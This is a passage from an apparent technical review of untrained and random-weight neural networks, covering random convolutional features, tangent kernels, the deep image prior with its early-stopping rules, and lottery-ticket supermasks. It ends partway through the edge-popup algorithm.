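The theorem identifies the best input but does not show how selectively a unit responds to it, or whether that selectivity helps with object recognition. Saxe and colleagues therefore removed convolution and measured how much classification performance fell. Their altered networks kept the same windows, squaring and pooling but used a different random filter at each position, so the Fourier argument no longer applied. They compared 11 architectures with and without convolution, drawing random weights several times for each and training a linear classifier on the outputs. The images were greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and of NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

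Convolution raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. This supports the explanation, but the effect is small. Networks without convolution still did significantly better than the same kind of classifier trained on raw pixels, which got 72.6 percent on NORB and 28.2 percent on CIFAR-10. The best random convolutional network reached 53.2 percent on CIFAR-10, so most of its advantage over raw pixels probably came from the local windows, the squaring and the pooling. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian weights worked equally well as long as the distribution was centred on zero.

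### Choosing the architecture instead of training the filters

To compare random filters with trained ones, Saxe and colleagues fitted the filters of the same 11 architectures to unlabelled images and then fine-tuned them with labels, which improved every architecture. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the best trained network reached 59.5 percent accuracy and the best random one 53.2 percent. The random network's improvement over raw pixels was about four fifths of the trained network's. The fine-tuning lasted only 80 steps of an optimization algorithm, so longer training might have widened the gap.

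Many of the trained networks did worse than random networks with a different filter size, pooling size or stride (the step by which the filter moves). Within this range of designs, choosing a good architecture could help as much as training the filters. Saxe and colleagues also took the architecture of a trained system that had scored 96.1 percent on the full NORB dataset, made it convolutional and gave it random filters. It scored 95.2 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for an earlier trained convolutional network. But the best system in their comparison reached 97.2 percent, and the random network's design came from work on trained networks, so it already reflected some of what earlier researchers had learned from data.

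Architectures that did well with random filters also tended to do well after training. Saxe and colleagues used this to speed up the search for a good architecture by ranking candidates on their random-weight accuracy and training only the best few. Evaluating one candidate on the greyscale CIFAR-10 images took 1 hour instead of 28. On each dataset, the architecture that did best after training was among the top three with random weights, so training only those three would have been enough to find it. Using the method to choose the first layer of a two-layer network raised its trained accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6 percent with hand-picked settings to 73.1 percent.

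The ranking has to average over several draws, because accuracy can vary a lot between them. It also needs labels to fit a classifier for each candidate. Saxe and colleagues left open whether the correlation would hold for deeper networks with other activation functions.

### A single unit that random features cannot fit

A network with frozen filters has to make do with the filters it happened to get. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved how costly this can be. They considered every predictor of the form

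N(x) = u₁f₁(x) + … + uᵣfᵣ(x),

in which the r features come from a fixed random distribution and only the coefficients u depend on the data. The features can be almost anything, including the outputs of deep networks, as long as their magnitude does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs d. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the function to be learned is one ReLU unit, max(0, w\*·x + b\*), whose weight vector w\* has length d². For some choice of w\* and b\*, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

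r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(Ω(d)),

where Ω(d) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to d. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in the number of inputs. If the features begin by multiplying the input by a random matrix, as ordinary networks do, the bound holds for every w\* of that length.

The features are drawn at random before the target is chosen, so the same features have to work for every direction w\* might take. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, and the fine detail of a steep ReLU unit along one of them is almost uncorrelated with that of units along the others. Each fixed feature can match only a few of these units well, so approximating them all takes either exponentially many features or enormous coefficients that amplify very weak correlations. Gradient descent avoids the problem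 by turning a unit's weights toward w\*, and researchers had already shown that it can learn a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs.

The theorem does ask for a very close fit. With a bias of zero, the mean square of the target is d⁴/2, which is 50 million for 100 inputs, while the permitted error is 0.02. Random features can learn some simpler functions. Yehudai and Shamir proved this for polynomials of low degree, although the number of units in their proof grows as d to the power 12k² for degree k, or d⁴⁸ for a quadratic. (That many units are enough, but fewer may do.)

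Their main target was a group of papers proving that very large networks can learn. Those proofs work by showing that the weights stay close to their initial values, so they cover only functions that random features could also learn. They therefore can't explain the success of even a single trained unit.

### Fixed kernels against trained networks

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a steep ReLU unit, so it does not establish how large the gap is for photographs. A fairer test compares a trained convolutional network with a fixed kernel for the same architecture. The random network's own kernel is equivalent to training only a readout on unlimited random features, while the neural tangent kernel corresponds to training all the weights.

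*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) introduced the first efficient exact method for computing the tangent kernel of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 6 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding trained network without batch normalization. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports the earlier kernel's best accuracy as about 78 percent and describes improvements that raised a fixed kernel's accuracy to 89 percent, matching AlexNet. The improved kernel was a random-features kernel that used extra pooling and mirrored copies of the training images. Its first layer consisted of random patches cut from images, so some of the filters came from the data. Later trained networks were much more accurate than AlexNet.

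*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared kernels and networks more systematically on CIFAR-10 and found that the result depends on the architecture. For fully connected networks, the kernels were more accurate than the trained networks, even after adjustments to the learning rate and other settings. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed this gap, so random variation between training runs was probably the main cause. For convolutional networks without global pooling, the kernels were also more accurate at first. Adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and stopping training early improved the trained networks by 10 to 15 percentage points, which made them more accurate than the kernels.

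Trained convolutional networks with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over the whole image, beat their kernels from the start. Whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels, narrowed the gap to 1–2 percentage points. But averaging the predictions of several trained networks put them clearly ahead of the best kernels again.

The random-features kernel usually did better than the tangent kernel in these experiments, so training all the weights brings no advantage in itself if the features stay fixed. Lee and colleagues also trained a linearized version of the network with global pooling, which reached only about 70 percent accuracy on test images, less than either the kernel or the ordinary network. Much of this deficit came from extremely slow training. After more than 10 million steps, the linearized network had still fitted less than 90 percent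 of the training images, so comparing its score with the ordinary network's exaggerates the value of feature learning.

These results also qualify the close agreement between networks and their linearizations that Lee, Xiao and colleagues found in 2019. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) notes that a wide ResNet in that work seems to have stopped training at a training accuracy somewhat below 80 percent. A gap in test accuracy between the network and its linearization was already opening by then. Their agreement early in training does not show that they would still have agreed at the end.

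### What feature learning adds

Feature learning adjusts a limited number of units to the task, whereas a random network needs enough units to cover many possible tasks. Some of these adjustments are visible in the filters. When Jarrett and colleagues trained filters on colour photographs, the filters for colour were coarser than those for brightness, a difference that random draws from one distribution would not produce.

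Training also lets layers adapt to one another. In one Caltech-101 experiment, Jarrett and colleagues first trained the layers separately and got 66.0 percent accuracy. Training them together raised this to 68.7 percent. They attributed the gain to the second layer's influence on the first layer's features.

Training the filters helps more in later layers. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, classified ImageNet photographs by finding the training images with the most similar features at each of four layers. Accuracy rose toward the later layers only in trained networks. This fits the kernel calculation for random ReLU layers, in which each further layer makes different inputs look more alike. It may also help explain the small gap between trained and random filters in the one-layer network of 2009. Random filters with pooling already respond to stripes,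 much as trained first-layer filters do, and that network had no later layers for training to improve.

### Untrained networks on recent scientific benchmarks

In 2026, researchers in two scientific fields still found untrained networks hard to beat. The architecture might suit these tasks unusually well, or scoring well on the benchmarks might require only crude information that almost any method can extract. A baseline with no network helps distinguish these possibilities. The table gives results from the microscopy study by Svatko and colleagues and from *PISCES*, the solar-wind anomaly detector. The microscopy rows show strong examples of each kind of method, and the last row shows averages over several runs of each network.

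| Task and measure | Chance | No network | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding related genes (recall) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Matching drugs with the same mechanism (%) | 5 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| Matching repeats of the same drug (%) | 5 | 22.3 | 30.5 | 37.8 |
| Gene activity in kidney cancer (correlation) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Gene activity in melanoma (correlation) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
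| Solar-wind disturbances (average precision) | 0.119 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.306 |

The solar-wind result mostly reflects the energy of the input and has little to do with a strong architecture. PISCES is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns from unlabelled measurements and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. With random weights, its output is almost zero, with less than half a percent of the input's energy, so the reconstruction error roughly equals the input's energy, which is high during violent disturbances. Computing that energy directly, with no network, gives practically the same average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank disturbed periods above quiet ones).

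The trained network, by contrast, reconstructed its input too well. Its skip connections carry detail past the compression step, so it could partly reproduce the anomalies, which lowered their reconstruction error. When the PISCES researchers weakened these connections after training, by an amount chosen on separate validation data, average precision rose from 0.306 to 0.376. All eleven trained runs then exceeded the untrained average, which stayed at 0.337. This suggests that the trained network had learned something useful that the original scoring method did not reveal, but the researchers designed the test after seeing the original test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

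Trained runs also detected 20 percent of the catalogued events at their alarm thresholds, compared with 10 percent for untrained runs. But the trained networks raised 2.6 times as many separate alarms, so this comparison is inconclusive too.

Results in microscopy are more mixed. The gene-finding benchmark, RxRx3-core, contains images of cells in which researchers have switched off one of 736 genes. A network turns the images into a profile for each gene, and its score is the share of known gene relationships that appear among the 5 percent most similar pairs of profiles. The benchmark uses no fitted classifier, so the untrained result depends even less on data than those of Saxe and colleagues. An untrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 0.19, compared with 0.20 for OpenPhenom, a model of similar design trained on large collections of cell images.

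Simple pixel statistics, which record the mean, spread and skewness of each colour channel and ignore shape, scored 0.16. That is about three quarters of OpenPhenom's improvement over chance. A single layer of random filters with pooling did about as well as the untrained transformer. Trained and untrained transformers also ranked the gene pairs similarly, which suggests they relied on much the same information.

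Architecture did affect the results on RxRx3-core, where ResNets scored poorly with or without training. An untrained ResNet-50 averaged only about 0.10 across the benchmark's sources of known relationships, well below the pixel statistics. The transformer's advantage over ResNet may therefore come mainly from losing less of the simple information in the pixels. Svatko and colleagues found that the ResNet features had collapsed, with most of their variation in only two dimensions. In Saxe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, random filters nearly doubled the accuracy of raw pixels, so the architecture itself clearly helped.

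Training did help on other microscopy tasks. Models trained on tissue images predicted gene activity in kidney cancer about three times as well as untrained networks. In melanoma they did twice as well, although counting the cells also beat the untrained networks there. In a test with eight drugs, every method detected the effects of some, no method detected the effects of others, and only trained models reliably recognized a few. Averaging over all eight would hide the cases in which training matters most.

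Svatko and colleagues attribute the close results mainly to the benchmarks and recommend that new ones clearly separate trained models from untrained baselines. Weaknesses in the trained models probably contributed too. On a balanced portion of RxRx3-core, two larger models trained on private collections of cell images achieved about 1.5 times the recall of the other models, so even this benchmark can detect gains from training.

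## Restoring an image with a network trained on no other image

Convolutional networks can also produce images. Some repair noisy, blurred or incomplete photographs, and they usually learn to do this from large collections of images. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) instead fitted a randomly initialized network to a single damaged photograph. They found that, partway through the fitting, the network's output was often a cleaner version of the photograph.

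### The algorithm

The method assumes that y = Ax + noise, where x is the intact image, y is the damaged one, and A is a known operation. In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged. In inpainting, which fills in missing areas, A deletes the missing pixels. In super-resolution, which enlarges a small image, A shrinks the large one. In computed tomography (CT), A computes the X-ray measurements that a slice through an object would produce.

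Agreement with y is not enough to identify x. Many large images shrink to the same small one, and the image that agrees best with a noisy photograph is the noisy photograph itself. Restoration methods therefore need a prior, a preference for some images over others. Total variation, a common hand-designed prior, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. The deep image prior has no such penalty and relies on the network:

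1. Fill an array z with random noise and keep it fixed.
2. Draw the network's weights θ at random.
3. Compute the output image f(z; θ) and the loss ‖A f(z; θ) − y‖², the squared difference between what this image would look like after the damage and the damaged image itself.
4. Move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a limited number of times, often about 2,000, and take f(z; θ) as the restored image.

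The deep image prior fits all its weights, about two million in the default network, to the image being restored. The network counts as untrained only in the sense that it has no dataset. Velasquez, Jha and Alkhouri (2025), in *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks*, call this "dataless" and distinguish it from one-shot learning, which adapts a network already trained on other data. Each restoration starts again from random weights and, in the original experiments, took several minutes on a graphics processor.

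Other images still have some influence through the people who choose the settings. Ulyanov and colleagues found that the result of filling a large hole depended on the learning rate, although one learning rate worked for most of the images they tried. The architecture and the number of steps are also settings that people choose.

### What the network fits first

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, so a network with two million weights can reproduce almost any such image, including pure noise. Ulyanov and colleagues tested whether such a network fits some images faster than others. They fitted the same architecture to a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two. The shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed between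 them must come from how the pixels are arranged.

The same order appears within a single image. When the target was a heavily compressed picture with blocky artifacts, the output reproduced most of the picture but few of the blocks after 2,400 steps, and it reproduced the blocks too after 50,000 steps.

Restoration studies usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large, and an increase of 3 means it is about half as large. The table compares super-resolution scores on two standard sets of test images. Bicubic interpolation is the ordinary smooth enlargement method found in image editors, and LapSRN is a convolutional network trained on many images. The last column gives the share of LapSRN's improvement over bicubic interpolation that the deep image prior achieved.

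| Test set and enlargement | Bicubic | Best other method without a training set | Deep image prior | LapSRN | Part of LapSRN's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set5, 4× | 28.44 | 28.85 | 29.89 | 31.58 | 46% |
| Set14, 4× | 26.05 | 26.46 | 27.00 | 28.13 | 46% |
| Set5, 8× | 24.37 | 25.42 | 25.88 | 26.10 | 87% |
| Set14, 8× | 23.09 | 23.96 | 24.15 | 24.35 | 84% |

Ulyanov and colleagues judged by eye that their method closes most of the gap between untrained and trained methods. The scores support this at 8× but not at 4×, where the method closes only about 40 percent of the gap to a stronger trained network, SRResNet. One possible reason for the difference is that an image shrunk by a factor of eight keeps only one pixel in 64, perhaps too few for knowledge of other photographs to improve a pixel-by-pixel score much.

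The denoising test used nine colour images with noise of standard deviation 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, which gave the noisy images a PSNR of about 20. The deep image prior reached 29.22, or 31.00 after averaging the last outputs of two runs. The best hand-designed competitor in this test, CBM3D, which looks for similar patches within the image, reached 31.42. On a separate benchmark of real camera noise, the deep image prior reached 41.95 and CBM3D 30.13.

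To test inpainting, the researchers randomly deleted half the pixels in each of 11 images. On every image, the deep image prior scored higher than convolutional sparse coding, which builds the image from a dictionary of small patterns. The average difference was 2.3 decibels. The comparison is fair because the dictionary also came from the damaged image alone. The network could also continue a texture into a large hole, but Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill in something like a missing face, because the damaged image doesn't determine what belongs there.

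### Why stopping early removes noise

The linearized network, the first-order approximation around the initial weights, gives a simple account of this order. Let J be the matrix of gradients of every output pixel with respect to every weight, taken at the random starting point. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, derive the effect of one step of gradient descent with step size η:

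f(t+1) = f(t) − η K Aᵀ(A f(t) − y), where K = JJᵀ.

K is the neural tangent kernel, here a table with one entry for each pair of pixels. In denoising, A drops out. The eigenvectors of K are then patterns that the network fits independently of one another. If the pattern numbered i has eigenvalue σᵢ², each step multiplies the remaining difference from y along that pattern by 1 − ησᵢ². After t steps, the remaining fraction is

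(1 − ησᵢ²)^t.

Patterns with large eigenvalues appear in the output quickly. In convolutional generators these are smooth patterns, and fine detail has small eigenvalues.

For example, a clean image might contain 100 units of a smooth pattern with ησ² = 0.1 and 1 unit of a fine pattern with ησ² = 0.001. If noise adds 5 units to each, the network is fitting 105 units of the smooth pattern and 6 of the fine one. We assume its output starts at zero.

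| Steps | Smooth pattern in output (clean value 100) | Fine pattern in output (clean value 1) | Total squared error against the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,001 |
| 50 | 104.5 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 105.0 | 6.0 | 50 |

After 50 steps the network has fitted more than 99 percent of the smooth target but only 5 percent of the fine one. It is missing most of the true fine detail, which adds little error because there was little of it, and it has avoided nearly all of the fine noise. By step 5,000 it has fitted that noise as well. The noise in the smooth pattern remains in either case, so stopping early acts as a filter that keeps smooth structure and removes fine structure. A real image has far more fine patterns than smooth ones, so continuing adds much more error than in this example.

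The filter suits photographs because most of their energy is in smooth patterns, while the energy of independent pixel noise is spread evenly over all patterns. Shuffling a photograph's pixels also spreads out its energy, so the network fits a shuffled photograph much more slowly.

Inpainting depends on the entries of K that link different pixels. A missing pixel contributes nothing to the loss, so it would never change if gradient descent adjusted the pixels directly. When gradient descent adjusts the network's weights instead, each step changes the missing pixel by a sum of the errors at the known pixels, weighted by the corresponding entries of K. Alkhouri and colleagues describe conditions under which a linearized network recovers the missing parts exactly from noise-free measurements. The kernel must be limited to certain patterns, the true image must consist entirely of those patterns,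 and the measurements must not erase any of them. Real images satisfy these conditions at best approximately.

### Upsampling, convolution and depth

Some of the preference for smooth images is visible before the first optimization step. Ulyanov and colleagues found that networks with random weights produced blotches and repeating textures that looked nothing like the noise in z. Deeper networks produced larger structures, and skip connections mixed structures of several sizes. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) applied the infinite-width limit of random networks to images. They proved that as the number of channels per layer grows, these random images approach a stationary Gaussian process, in which the covariance between two pixels depends only on their relative position.

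In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) tracked the network's output during fitting. They found that the convolutional layers separate the image into its frequency components and fit each at its own rate, low frequencies first. This tendency, called spectral bias, resembles the bias toward simple functions in random classifiers.

Much of the usual architecture is unnecessary for the effect. The deep decoder, which Reinhard Heckel and Paul Hand introduced in 2019, has no encoder, no skip connections and no trainable filters wider than one pixel. Each layer mixes the channels at every pixel separately, enlarges the result by fixed bilinear upsampling, applies ReLU and normalizes the channels. The weights never combine neighbouring pixels, so all the spatial structure comes from the upsampling. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias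 of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) describes the deep decoder as the part of a convolutional generator that matters for restoring images.

Interpolation is itself a convolution with a fixed, smooth filter, so this is consistent with Chakrabarty and Maji's emphasis on convolution. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi derived the kernel for a two-layer version of the deep decoder. Its patterns are close to sine and cosine waves ordered from low to high frequency, and the eigenvalues shrink by a roughly constant factor from each wave to the next. Repeated smoothing therefore seems to produce the bias, whether or not the filters are trainable.

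A deep decoder can also be too small to fit noise at all. The standard version has 100,224 weights, about one for every eight numbers in a 512 by 512 colour image. For a decoder with one layer and k channels, Heckel and Hand proved that the share of the noise's energy that any choice of weights can reproduce is, with high probability, at most

20 k² log(n₀) / n,

where n₀ is the number of pixels before the enlargement and n the number after it. With 16 channels and an enlargement from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 pixels, the limit is about 22 percent. Such a network needs no stopping rule, but it also has trouble with fine textures. Versions with more weights than pixels can fit noise eventually and rely on stopping early, like the original method.

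Depth widens the differences in speed. Alkhouri and colleagues computed the kernel of a small convolutional network for one-dimensional signals. With three layers, the largest singular value of the kernel was more than 4,000 times the smallest. With 15 hidden layers, the ratio exceeded 10 billion, so in practice some patterns would never appear.

The best architecture depends on the task. In the camera-noise test, the default network of Ulyanov and colleagues scored 41.95 decibels, a U-Net with wider skip connections 35.05 and a ResNet 31.95. They suspected that the wide connections let the U-Net fit noise too quickly, while the ResNet fitted everything too slowly. This spread of 10 decibels is far larger than most differences between methods in this field. For filling holes, deeper networks did better, and a U-Net's skip connections made the results much worse. A convolutional architecture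 therefore does not guarantee a good prior, and researchers have had to find suitable architectures by trial and error.

### Limits of the linear account

In the one-dimensional experiment with three layers, ordinary gradient descent closely followed the kernel's predictions. Most applications instead use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight separately. Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, point out that the kernel description no longer holds with Adam, even for very wide networks. Smooth structure still appears first in practice, as the kernel predicts, but the formula for the remaining error does not apply exactly.

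The kernel also depends on the input. Arridge and colleagues computed the kernel's leading patterns for an X-ray scan of a walnut. The patterns were unrelated to the walnut when the input z was random noise, but looked like the walnut when z was a rough reconstruction of it. In the second case, some of the prior comes from the measurements as well as the architecture.

Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, analysed training with momentum, which is closer to practice. They proved that a sufficiently wide network converges quickly and derived a bound on when to stop training. But the proofs cover only fully connected networks, which have no upsampling or convolution, so they cannot explain why the method reproduces photographs more readily than noise.

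### Deciding when to stop

It is hard to tell when to stop training because the loss keeps falling while the image gets worse. The best stopping point also varies between images. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats with the same starting weights and settings, and each reached its best quality after a different number of steps.

The walnut scan shows how much the choice of when to stop matters. Arridge and colleagues reconstructed a slice of 501 by 501 pixels from 7,680 measurements, about one for every 33 pixels. The best image came after 1,282 steps and scored 28.58. After 10,000 steps the score had dropped to 17.55, which corresponds to a mean squared error almost 13 times as large. Finding the best step requires a reference image, which a real application would not have. Here it came from a much more detailed scan.

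A popular automatic rule, which Hengkang Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, stops training when the output's variation over a window of recent steps reaches its low point. The variation is large while the main structure forms, falls as the image settles, and rises again when noise enters. On the walnut, the rule stopped at step 2,189 with a score of 26.10, slightly below the 26.88 of a total-variation reconstruction. The comparison favours total variation because the researchers had tuned its strength against the reference image. Even so, the basic method might have done no better than this decades-old prior.

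Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, found that fine texture can disturb the variance rule, because the output may fluctuate long before overfitting begins. They started from an ideal case with two photographs of the same scene, y₁ and y₂, whose noise is independent. If the network sees only y₁, its output x̂ at any step satisfies, on average over the noise in y₂,

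(1/n)‖x̂ − y₂‖² = (1/n)‖x̂ − x‖² + σ².

Here n is the number of pixels and σ² is now the variance of the noise. Since σ² is constant, the step whose output best matches the second photograph is also the step whose output is closest to the clean image. With many pixels, one extra photograph is enough to find that step accurately.

Usually there is no second photograph, so Huang and colleagues construct substitutes. For colour images, they compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy image, because the channels share most of their structure but little of their noise. For greyscale images, they leave about 2 percent of the pixels out of the fitting and check the output against those. In a third version, they add output channels to the network and fit them to copies of the image with added noise.

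Across four sets of photographs and three kinds of noise, the variance rule stopped at images that were on average 0.6 to 3.2 decibels worse than the best one in the run. The gap was 0.2 to 0.7 decibels for the colour-channel rule and 0.1 to 0.5 for the extra-channel rule. The comparison used the same runs for every rule, and those runs had the extra output channels, so the variance rule was not in its usual setting. Unlike an older statistical method, none of the new rules needs an accurate estimate of the noise level.

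Other researchers change the method so that it matters less when fitting stops. Adding a total-variation penalty to the walnut reconstruction left the peak score almost unchanged but raised the score after 10,000 steps from 17.55 to 26.32. Another approach feeds the output back in as the next input and penalizes differences between the two. Optimal Eye Surgeon uses the damaged image to select a small part of the random weights, 5 percent in one test, and removes the rest before fitting begins.

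### Comparisons with trained methods in medicine

The deep image prior is a natural fit for medical scanning, because large sets of complete scans are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. Some results there are better than its super-resolution scores would suggest. Alkhouri and colleagues compared two refined versions of the method with diffusion models, which learn from a dataset how to turn noise into realistic images. The tasks included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with a quarter of the usual measurements and CT with 18 viewing angles. The untrained methods matched or beat the diffusion models, with the clearest advantage in the two medical tasks. Alkhouri and colleagues also report that one of the untrained methods surpassed MoDL, a network trained specifically for MRI reconstruction.

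These comparisons call for some caution. Alkhouri and colleagues show only one example image per task, and several of them had developed the untrained methods. The CT measurements were simulated without noise, which removes the main weakness of the deep image prior.

In the walnut tests, by contrast, which used real measurements, learning from other images evidently improved the results in a way that better handling of the untrained network did not. Without any learned component, the refined versions all peaked between 28.4 and 28.8, close to the basic method's 28.58. Combining the network with a denoiser trained on other images raised the peak to 30.98, which cut the mean squared error by about 40 percent compared with the basic method's best image. The score was still 30.97 after 10,000 steps, so the denoiser also practically removed the stopping problem.

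Pretraining the network itself helped less. Arridge and colleagues first trained it to reconstruct artificial images of ellipses. The pretrained network started at about 24 decibels instead of 6 and overfitted less, but its peak was 0.6 decibels lower than when it started from random weights. They advise pretraining only on data that closely resemble the target images. This may also partly explain why untrained methods can compete in medicine, where suitable data are scarce.

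### Pictures from a random recognition network

The deep image prior adjusts a network's weights and keeps its input fixed. Researchers who want to see what a recognition network has learned often freeze the weights instead, start from an image of random noise, and adjust its pixels until the network responds in a chosen way. The resulting pictures can look striking, but training may not be the reason.

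*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) repeated three such experiments with random weights in VGG-19, a deep network for recognizing objects. The first experiment was to record a layer's response to a photograph and search for an image that gave the same response. The random network produced better reconstructions than a copy trained on 1.3 million photographs. For one layer, 100 search steps with random weights gave a better image than 2,000 with trained ones. From the last pooling layer, the search rarely recovered even the outlines with trained weights, but it still produced a recognizable picture with random ones.

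A reconstruction shows what information a layer has kept, and random layers keep a great deal. A network that recognizes objects can discard details that don't affect its answer, such as the exact position of a flamingo, and training probably causes some of this loss. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the random network is better at recognizing what an image shows.

The weights depended partly on data. Kun He and colleagues built the network layer by layer, drew several sets of weights for each layer, and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. This selection made the results more consistent, but purely random weights also gave smaller reconstruction errors than trained ones.

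The second experiment concerned texture. Leon Gatys and colleagues had shown in 2015 that a trained VGG network can generate new samples of a texture such as gravel or brick. For each pair of feature maps, their method multiplies the two values at every position and adds up the products. The sums record which features occur together but not where. The method then adjusts a noise image until its sums match those of the example. Gatys and colleagues had got only noise when they used random weights, which suggested that the trained filters were essential.

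Kun He and colleagues suspected that the layers were poorly balanced. They scaled each layer's contribution by the size of its effect on the pixels, and the random network then produced textures that they judged almost indistinguishable from the originals. The trained network was slightly better at neatly arranged patterns. In the third experiment, which repainted a photograph in the style of an artwork, the trained network produced slightly smoother lines. These results were judged by eye, but they are enough to overturn the conclusion drawn from the earlier failure, because the choice of scaling had caused that failure.

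A convincing texture or reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, unless a random network fails at the same task under settings that suit the random network. Some visualization methods also use a second network, trained on photographs, to make the results look natural, so features of the picture may come from that network instead. Ulyanov and colleagues replaced it with a deep image prior, which is not trained on photographs, and still obtained interpretable images from the late layers of a trained AlexNet. They also searched for images that most strongly activate the output for a class, such as "goose" or "cheeseburger". These images do depend on the classifier's training, because the outputs of a random network don't correspond to particular classes.

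## Finding accurate subnetworks by masking random weights

A mask sets some of a network's random weights to zero and leaves the rest at their initial values, whereas a readout adds fitted weights to the network. With a well-chosen mask, a random network can classify photographs as accurately as some fully trained networks. But the successful searches for such masks use labels and gradients, much as ordinary training does, so it is debatable whether the resulting network is untrained in any useful sense.

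### Winning tickets and supermasks

The search for masks grew out of pruning, which makes trained networks smaller by deleting weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained on its own, can match the full network's test accuracy in the same number of steps or fewer. To find these "winning tickets", they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and repeated the cycle. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tickets often had less than a fifth of the original weights. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and were less accurate when they started from new random weights. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later researchers working with larger networks had to reset the weights to their values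 from early in training instead of their initial ones.

A winning ticket is only a good starting point for training. A "strong lottery ticket" is a subnetwork that performs its task without any change to its weight values.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across such subnetworks while studying why winning tickets train so well (*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, 2019). They took a mask that keeps the weights with the largest values after training and applied it to the initial weights, without retraining. The masked network classified nearly 40 percent of MNIST digits correctly, while a random mask left it at chance, about 10 percent. They used the term "supermask" for a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance.

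Two of their experiments help explain this. In one, they gave the surviving weights of winning tickets new values before retraining. The tickets trained poorly unless each new value had the same sign as the original. With the right signs, they trained consistently well even when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude, so the signs seem to be the part of the initial weights that matters.

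In the other experiment, freezing the deleted weights at zero generally worked better than freezing them at their initial values. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this was because training had already been shrinking most of these weights. To test this, they zeroed a deleted weight only if training had moved it toward zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This did as well as the original method when they deleted few weights and better when they deleted many. Zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero did worse than zeroing weights at random. A good mask therefore moves many weights in the direction training would have moved them.

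*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) describes a similar effect in a very small network. Applying the final mask to the initial weights only removed weights, yet it produced many of the weight patterns that the network uses to represent features. Training the remaining quarter of the weights added more patterns and raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.963.

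Zhou and colleagues next built a mask that keeps weights that end up large and have the same sign before and after training. With no retraining, the masked network reached 80 percent accuracy on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86 and 41 percent.

All of these masks came from fully trained networks, so they contained some information from training. Zhou and colleagues therefore also learned masks directly. They kept each weight with some probability in each forward pass and used gradient descent to adjust these probabilities instead of the weights. A network with four convolutional layers reached 65.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.4 percent when they trained its weights.

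Scaling up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones improved accuracy considerably. With signed constants as well, a six-layer network reached 76.5 percent, close to the 78.3 percent it reached with trained weights. The four- and six-layer networks also overfitted significantly, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop the search early. Evidently a mask, like trained weights, can fit peculiarities of the training images.

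### Edge-popup

When a network samples its mask afresh for every forward pass, it almost never uses the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients noisy. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the sampling with a fixed rule. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random, freeze them, and give each weight w a score s.
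2. In each layer, keep the k percent of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Run a batch of training images through the remaining network and compute the loss L.
4. Update every score, including the scores of zeroed weights, by

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

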